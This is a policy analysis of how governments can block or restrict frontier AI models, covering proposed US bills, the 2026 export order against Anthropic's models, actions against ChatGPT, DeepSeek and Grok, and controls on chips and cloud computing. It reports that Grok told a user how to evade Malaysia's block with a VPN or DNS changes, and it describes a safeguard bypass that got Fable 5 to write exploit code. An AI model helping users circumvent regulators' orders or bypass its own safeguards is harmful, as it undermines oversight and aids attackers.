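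The drawback is that the government bears the whole burden of proof before a release can be blocked. It would need to find the evidence, explain it to a judge who may know little about AI, and answer the developer's experts. The word "imminent" could be especially troublesome, because a model that can help make a biological weapon might be dangerous for years without any particular attack being close. Judges would rarely block a release if they required evidence of an approaching attack. The power would be much more useful if it were enough to show that people could download the model next week.

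The same paper suggested fast-tracking lawsuits in urgent cases, or letting an agency impose a temporary remedy that would lapse unless a court upheld it. The temporary remedy would answer much of the objection and bring the draft close to the FRONTIER Act, except that a judge rather than the Secretary would decide whether the order became lasting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

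| Proposal | What triggers the power | Who decides | Time limits | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Failure to join the testing programme or supply materials | The bill itself bars release; Energy Department runs the tests | None for finishing a test | No special procedure |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | District court, after a final order |
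| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has occurred outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | No expiry date | Appeals court, within 60 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three sources | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | 72 hours for the evaluator's report | A judge makes the order |

None of these proposals is law. In mid-September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill, but House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). In October, Anthropic's representatives were still showing lawmakers a draft of the company's text. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse when it ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce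 it.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on another bill. Sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) said it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. A few days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

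For now, the federal government relies on a voluntary scheme. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to submit advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, calls the scheme "not-so 'voluntary'" because the government can threaten export controls. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration's approach was "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked for a process set out in statute. Developers currently can't know what evidence would satisfy the government or how to challenge a decision against them.

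### A dangerous finding a week before launch

Suppose that a week before a developer plans to release a model, an independent evaluator reports that the model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a dangerous virus. The developer accepts that the model has this knowledge, but believes that its filters will stop users from accessing it.

In the EU, the provider has a duty to reduce the risk, so releasing the model with inadequate filters would break the law. But the AI Office may not know about the report. If it hears on Tuesday, it can call the provider at once and follow up with an Article 91 request. The provider would send its evidence on the filters, and the Office would have to decide whether that was enough or whether to evaluate the model itself. Even if it skipped the optional dialogues, it would struggle to finish a careful evaluation by Monday. The best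 realistic outcome is that the provider agrees to wait. If it refuses, the model will probably go on sale while the Office continues its investigation, and the Office may request a restriction or withdrawal later.

Under a full approval scheme, the authority could withhold approval without proving that the model's filters fail. The developer would have to show that they work, perhaps by paying outside experts to attack them for several weeks. If the filters were already good, the developer would have lost those weeks of sales and its customers would have waited needlessly. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, a developer that had cooperated with the testing programme could still launch on Monday.

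Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have until Thursday to report to the Commerce Department. The department would then have Friday and the weekend to study the report, decide whether to act and put its case to a judge. It would have to show that the risk was imminent and large enough, while the developer's lawyers presented the evidence for the filters. Judges can act within days when they have to, but one faced with conflicting experts might well want more time. The launch would go ahead unless the judge ordered a pause.

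The FRONTIER Act would be faster. If the developer was large enough to need a licensed evaluator, the Secretary would have the report by Thursday. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order the same day if the risk counted as imminent. The order would give both sides up to 45 days to test the filters. The AI Kill Switch Act would not let the government stop the launch, because the only evidence comes from a test and no incident has occurred.

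These differences matter less if the developer will run the model on its own servers, because an order issued after release can still end everyone's access. If the developer publishes the weights, an order issued after release can stop it from distributing more copies, but people who have already downloaded the model will still have it and may be able to remove the filters.

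## What happened when models were taken off the market

Governments have already used laws written for other purposes to make several AI companies withdraw a model or block a country's users. The largest case came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued an order under export-control law against Anthropic's two newest models, backed by the threat of prison.

### The letter of 12 June

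Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company now needed a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, unless they were lawful permanent residents.

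American citizens could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone that evening. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* pointed out that people don't state their nationality when they open an account and can easily disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN). Blocking foreign internet addresses would also have missed foreign nationals inside the United States.

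Keeping the models available to a few well-known American companies wouldn't have been simple either, since many of them employ foreign nationals. When the government later allowed some organisations to use the models again, it expressly exempted their foreign employees.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control agency, can send these letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS doesn't have to consult the public first. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

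Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the interim-control power before.

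### What the two sides said about the danger

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings on to the administration, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

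David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's side. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the order was a last resort. In his view, the bypass could make a cyberweapon work. An unnamed senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

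Lutnick's letter emphasized a different concern, the risk that foreign military-intelligence users could get the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Bloomberg found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary, according to its report in The Straits Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick seems to have named the legal risk without giving the facts behind it.

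Another report suggested that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026) noted in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the report relied on a single source and that Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, which is routine work for people who defend computer systems. The company then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all could do it. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

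Anthropic's evidence is much more specific than the government's, though it comes from the company with the most to lose. It also addresses only one of the two questions that Hoefer distinguishes. The comparison with the eight other models is nearly decisive if the government should restrict a model only for giving attackers something they can't get elsewhere, but it is irrelevant if a dangerous capability is enough by itself to justify a restriction.

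The government has a reasonable argument even on the narrower test. Fable 5's safeguards were all that separated the public from a model that Anthropic itself considered better at hacking than almost any human. An official who saw them fail once might well worry that they would fail again. But Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

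Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. These events make the government's stated reasons for the order harder to trust, but they don't show that those reasons were false.

### Whether answering a question is an export

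Export law covers intangible technology as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule would fit a model's weights quite well, but Anthropic's customers never receive them; they send prompts to its servers and get answers back.

Commerce had long treated remote access as a service. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have relied on for the view that using software in the cloud isn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

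Commerce could make two arguments for its reading:

- **Distillation.** A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might amount to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to the original source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports.
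- **The answers themselves.** Export rules define technology partly as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggested that some of a model's answers could meet this definition. Instructions for a cyberattack might be an example. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't specify any such answers or items.

The letter's worldwide scope is another difficulty, because the military-intelligence regulation concerns a defined set of countries. The letter covered Canadian accountants as well as Russian intelligence officers. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the regulation this way.

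The order's legal basis was therefore weak for ordinary users and stronger for employees with access to the weights. On 18 June four members of the House, including Obernolte and Lieu, asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for lifting the order. Their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) also questioned whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the Act sets for emerging technologies. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one.

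One customer, the software company Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left little for the court to vacate. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official now at CSIS, had warned that no company could rule out a repeat unless someone successfully challenged the measure or the government revoked it. Her comments appear in Perfil's *La ofensiva de Trump contra Anthropic plantea dudas legales*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

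### The criminal penalties behind the order

Anthropic disagreed with the order and had respectable legal arguments against it. It still complied within hours, partly because Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

Under the Export Control Reform Act, wilfully violating an export order is a crime. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison, according to the U.S. Code's *Penalties*. A court must also order anyone convicted of breaching certain controls to forfeit the proceeds.

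A $1 million fine, the same as the maximum under California's SB 53, would matter little to a company that investors valued at over $900 billion. But SB 53 carries no prison sentence. Lutnick addressed his letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so Amodei could hardly have claimed later that he didn't know about the licence requirement.

Commerce can also impose civil penalties without proving that anyone acted wilfully, but it must first offer a hearing. In early 2025 the maximum was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. If Commerce treated each foreign user as a separate violation, the company could be fined about $374 million for a thousand users. Commerce can also bar a violator from exporting controlled items, and after a criminal conviction it can bar the company from exporting anything for up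 to ten years.

The June order was binding in all three senses of "mandatory". The licence was a condition of serving foreign users. Serving them without one would have breached a duty backed by civil penalties, and doing so wilfully would have been a crime. Criminal law made the market exclusion hard to ignore, although the two are often presented as alternatives.

The threat of prison also made a legally doubtful order effective. If Anthropic had kept serving foreign users and a court had later found that remote access wasn't an export, its managers should have been acquitted, but they would have risked long prison sentences. Suing first would have been safer, though the company would still have had to comply until a judge intervened.

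### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily after the order. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He credited Anthropic with "significant progress" in the letter, which is quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). More than a hundred companies and some government agencies could use Mythos 5 again (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*), but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

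At about the same time, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic's competitors had evidently seen the risk of releasing a model against the government's wishes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after switching the models off. According to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on "protocols and standards and releases", including for future models.

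Anthropic gave more detail about its side of the arrangement:

- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government testers get early access to both the model and its safeguards.
- Anthropic will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
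- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had already begun some of this work. The company also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model. As a result, users get more refusals during ordinary coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work.

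The government therefore got a narrow technical fix and a much broader promise about future models, although no federal statute required either. The promise is so vague that a court would struggle to decide whether Anthropic had worked "diligently" with officials, and neither side published a penalty for breaking it. In practice, Commerce can enforce it by threatening another letter. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the voluntary vetting scheme the President had set up ten days before the order.

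Nobody has published an estimate of what the shutdown cost. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales of its newest models, just after it had filed confidentially to go public. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that customers whose software automatically switched to the latest model risked an interruption even if all their staff were American. The order also cut off the people who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair security flaws.

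### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to force a major chatbot, ChatGPT, offline. On 31 March 2023 it announced an urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, that stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on so much personal data, didn't properly inform people about it and didn't check whether users were children. A leak of some users' chat titles and payment details had drawn attention to ChatGPT earlier that month.

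As with Fable 5, OpenAI went further than the order literally required. It could hardly run a chatbot without processing what its users typed, so it blocked Italian internet addresses the same night. The company risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover if it ignored the Garante.

In April the Garante published a list of conditions, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after four weeks offline. It had added clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age confirmation step for Italian users. These concessions were real but had little to do with how dangerous the model was.

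The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the sudden block to measure what people lost. For *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they collected hourly data on the output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared how Italian users' output changed after the announcement with how it changed for users in other European countries over the same period. This comparison removes the effects of anything that influenced all the countries equally, such as the day of the week.

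Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days of the block and then recovered. To study how people bypassed the block, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier figures had moved similarly. Searches for tools that bypass internet restrictions rose significantly, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people adapted quickly but lost working time in doing so.

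The 50% figure covers only two days. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and separated them by experience. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. One possible explanation is that beginners had been losing time on the chatbot's mistakes. The first study alone therefore does not prove that blocking a model halves programmers' output.

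### DeepSeek and Grok

The Garante had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became very popular in January 2025. It asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored it. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order, so new users couldn't easily install it. People who already had the app could keep using it for a time. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model, R1, and the order could not recall them. DeepSeek did not agree to a set of changes in response, as OpenAI had in 2023.

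South Korea's privacy regulator got more from DeepSeek two weeks later, when it recommended that the company suspend its app while fixing its privacy practices. DeepSeek agreed and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. New downloads stopped on 15 February, though existing users and the website were unaffected. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including the text of their prompts, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

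Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children and spread them on his social network X. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January under its rules for online services, and Malaysia followed a day later under its communications law. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X and xAI two notices, and considered their answers inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse.

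Malaysia's block was easy to evade. In a reply to a user on X, Grok recommended using a VPN or changing DNS settings, which control how a device looks up internet addresses. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, on condition that X keep its written promises.

It isn't clear how much the two blocks achieved by themselves. On 14 January, X announced tighter limits on editing images of real people, but by then Britain's online safety regulator and California's Attorney General had also opened investigations. Criminal proceedings over Grok were also under way in France.

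### Speed, leverage and leakage

| Case | Legal basis | From order to effect | Duration | What the authority obtained | Main way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States, 2026 | Export controls | Hours | 19 days; less for approved Mythos users | New classifier; early access and information-sharing | Other models with similar abilities |
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Privacy law | Hours | 4 weeks | Privacy notices, objection form, age confirmation | VPNs and Tor |
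| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Privacy law | App left the stores before the order | Open-ended | No comparable changes | Installed apps; published weights |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Privacy law, by agreement | New downloads only | About 10 weeks | Revised privacy policy; end to one data transfer | Website; installed apps; published weights |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Rules for online services | Same day | 22 days | Written promises on safeguards | VPNs |
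| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Communications law | Same day | 12 days | Added safeguards | VPNs or changed DNS settings |

Exclusion can be very fast when the developer runs the model on its own servers and decides to comply. None of these authorities had to persuade a judge first, and the American one didn't publish its evidence even afterwards. This speed meant going without protections that Anthropic and some members of Congress wanted, such as known criteria and a chance to answer the evidence.

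A government's leverage depended on what the company stood to lose. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, whereas DeepSeek at first saw no reason to answer to the Garante. The United States had by far the strongest position, because it could act directly against Anthropic's offices, servers and managers. A foreign regulator can usually threaten only its own country's share of a company's business, but that may be enough if the market is large or the requested change is cheap.

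A developer's home government can also prevent most of the leakage. Italians could get round a national block by appearing to be in another country, but nobody could reach Fable 5 that way once Anthropic had turned it off worldwide. The remaining leakage was to other models. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could have got the abilities described in the Amazon report from one of them, perhaps a Chinese one. The order would have been much more useful against a capability that no other model had.

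None of the six actions enforced an AI safety law. Three were based on privacy law, two on rules about online content and one on export controls. The EU could not yet enforce its rules for general-purpose models when any of these actions was taken, and California's SB 53 gives the state no power to order a model off the market.

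## Cutting off chips, cloud computing and other services

Under service denial, the law requires a developer's suppliers to stop serving the developer. Unlike market exclusion, this leaves the model legal to sell but makes it harder to build or sell.

A developer needs thousands of chips months before it has a product, so cutting off chips can affect a model that doesn't exist yet. It can also affect a model the developer never means to sell, like the research prototype in the Hugging Face break-in. But the government has to rely on suppliers that usually want to keep the customer, and those suppliers also serve many companies that have done nothing wrong. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used export law too, but it was market exclusion because it restricted access to finished models.

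### Chips, and the data centres that rent them out

Since October 2022, American companies have generally needed a licence from BIS to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The controls still apply once the goods are abroad, so a foreign company that resells them may also need a licence. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment through South Korea to a blacklisted Chinese company. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) describes this as the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods.

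Chinese developers can rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. A company in Beijing can train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing anything. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such rentals provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of the power suitable for training the most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative.

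A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also covers companies from Macau and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts this to 758 H100s, or 223 of the newer B300s, which is very little computing power for a frontier developer.

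A supplier has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

The data centre's operator is responsible too. Suppose chips arrive lawfully in Malaysia to serve a local bank, and the operator later rents them to a Chinese developer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer that needs its own authorisation. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators that already provide such services must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. BIS will decide case by case.

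The Chinese developer Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that if Moonshot loses all overseas computing, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. These worst-case forecasts come from unnamed sources and were made within days of the rule taking effect. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

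According to a rough estimate from ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of China's rented computing that the rule actually stops would put China's computing for frontier models a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. Stopping half of it would cause a delay of five or six months. The rule does not affect models that Chinese developers have already released.

BIS's authority for the rule is doubtful, as in the Fable 5 case, because the agency had long treated remote access as a service rather than an export. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has not passed.

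### Suspending a cloud account

A developer that can't buy new chips can still use the ones it already owns. If it rents computing power, the cloud company can suspend its account and halt a training run almost immediately. But the cloud company has to know who its customer is, and a developer under restrictions can rent through a company with another name.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training powerful models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would also have let the department order cloud companies to close or restrict certain foreign accounts. The department had not finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

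Officials can sometimes stop a deal without using a formal power. In early November 2026, before the new rule came out, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after American officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. Nvidia has also started to restrict its own customers, requiring its partners to do 51% of their business with non-Chinese clients and to join its chip-tracking system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*.

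Nvidia's requirement is much looser than the law. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still satisfy Nvidia, although it would be more than six times over BIS's threshold.

All these measures concern foreign customers. None of them would let the government order a cloud provider to suspend the account of an American developer that broke California's SB 53 while training a model in Virginia. The export rule doesn't even stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, because chips that stay in the United States aren't exported.

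### App stores, payment services and internet providers

Removing an app from a store mostly affects new users, as it did with DeepSeek in Italy. It has little effect on business customers, who often connect their own software directly to a model without installing an app.

Britain's Online Safety Act gives the regulator, Ofcom, broader powers, which it calls "business disruption measures". Parliament wrote the Act to deal with harmful content on websites and apps, not the safety of frontier models. If a service keeps failing to meet its duties, Ofcom can ask a court to order businesses such as payment companies and advertising networks to stop working with it, so that it loses income. Ofcom can also ask the court to order internet providers or app stores to restrict access to it.

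Ofcom came close to using the second kind against an American-based suicide forum linked to more than 130 deaths in Britain. It investigated for over a year, fined the forum's provider £950,000 in May 2026 and prepared to seek a court order, according to The Straits Times' *British regulator fines suicide forum over $1.6 million, warns of UK block* (2026). The forum then tightened its own block on British visitors. In July Ofcom decided the legal grounds for an order no longer existed, even though the forum hadn't paid the fine.

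LBC's *Ofcom will take no further legal action against suicide forum* describes two gaps in the Act. An unpaid fine alone doesn't entitle Ofcom to seek an order. Ofcom also can't obtain a conditional order that would take effect if the site removed its block, so it would have to start again if that happened. Still, most British users without a VPN can no longer reach the forum, and the threat of an order may have helped bring that about.

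No court appears to have made a business disruption order yet. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that three of the sites Ofcom had fined were still running unchanged, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Those sites look like obvious candidates for an order.

A frontier developer could respond as the forum did, by blocking British users. That would probably remove the grounds for an order, and the developer could continue to train and sell the same model elsewhere. An order blocking access would work much like market exclusion, with internet providers enforcing it. An order would put pressure on the rest of the developer's business only if it made the developer lose a payment company or advertisers it relied on in other countries.

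### The Pentagon and its contractors

A government can also refuse to buy a developer's products and make its contractors do the same. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying. The designation followed Anthropic's refusal to lift its limits on military use, so the Pentagon used this power against a company for keeping restrictions on its models rather than for lacking them.

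Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have cut off much of Anthropic's computing power, because Amazon, which supplies it, is a military contractor. The formal designation was narrower, and Anthropic read it as covering only the use of its models in Pentagon contracts. The difference mattered because Anthropic could survive without those contracts but not without computing power.

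Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had based its designations on two statutes. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one designation and President Trump's instruction that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. These early rulings let Anthropic keep working with other agencies but left it shut out of Pentagon contracts.

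### Making chips depend on safety laws

Most of these controls have little to do with how safely anyone develops AI. Even if Moonshot adopted every precaution in the European code of practice, its data centres would still need a licence, while a careless developer in France would not be affected. The BIS rule is meant to slow down a rival country. Slowing it down may reduce some risks, but the rule gives Moonshot no reason to test its models more carefully.

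The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule came a little closer. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to limit how many advanced chips most countries could receive. The default allowance was 790 million units of processing performance, or about 50,000 H100s, and a country could get up to twice that by making national security commitments to the United States, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). These commitments did not cover how developers tested their models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

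The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed certain laws, including one requiring the federal government to review and approve AI products before release. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws.

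A serious argument for the export ban is that if only the United States restricted AI, developers could move their work to a country that didn't, and they would need chips to do it. The bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as open to slowing down if others do too. Denying chips to countries without safety laws would give their governments a strong reason to pass some.

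As written, though, the condition covers far more than safety. The required laws must also prevent AI from displacing workers and share AI companies' wealth with the public. They must ensure that new data centres create union jobs and don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. A country with an excellent system for approving models could still lose access to chips because of its labour law.

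The bill doesn't define "comparable" or let the Commerce Secretary grant licences to trustworthy buyers. The ban would start on the day of enactment, before the United States had the laws it was demanding from others. The EU would presumably fail the test, because the AI Act doesn't require official approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale. So at first the ban would probably cut off nearly every American ally.

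It would also depend on a country's laws rather than a developer's conduct, so a reckless developer in a country with a law could keep buying chips while a careful one in a country without a law could not. A narrower version might attach conditions to each licence. BIS already does this for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. It requires the buyer to screen its customers and an independent laboratory to test the chips. It could also require the buyer to have outside experts evaluate any frontier model trained on the chips, though it would need some way to check that this was done.

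The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and is not law.

### Smuggling, bystanders and misuse

Chips are small and valuable, so smugglers can get round controls on them. In December 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports that Taiwan has indicted nine people over server smuggling.

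Companies that appear legitimate can buy chips on a far larger scale than $160 million, which weakens the usual argument that smuggling can't supply enough for frontier training. At an assumed $30,000 each, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips, while ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent 1.2 million. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 250,000 at the same price. American authorities are conducting a criminal investigation into whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

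An export control that works can still weaken later ones. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that Tencent and Alibaba executives have told investors they expect Chinese developers to rely more on domestic chips. If Huawei's chips become good enough for long training runs, the United States will have much less to withhold. Making chip sales conditional on safety would have the same problem, though perhaps to a lesser degree, because a developer could meet the condition and keep buying American chips.

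Other customers bear part of the burden. The November rule also tightened the checks on factories that make chips for Chinese designers. According to ChinaTalk, the manufacturers TSMC and Samsung responded by pausing shipments to some Chinese companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that data centres in Asia now have spare capacity they can't easily rent out.

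BIS can reduce this harm with exemptions, but developers could exploit each one. For example, the rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users. The operator of the two largest sites serving Chinese companies in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a short-video company, probably ByteDance, so it could try to claim this exemption. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content, so BIS would have to check what the chips are used for.

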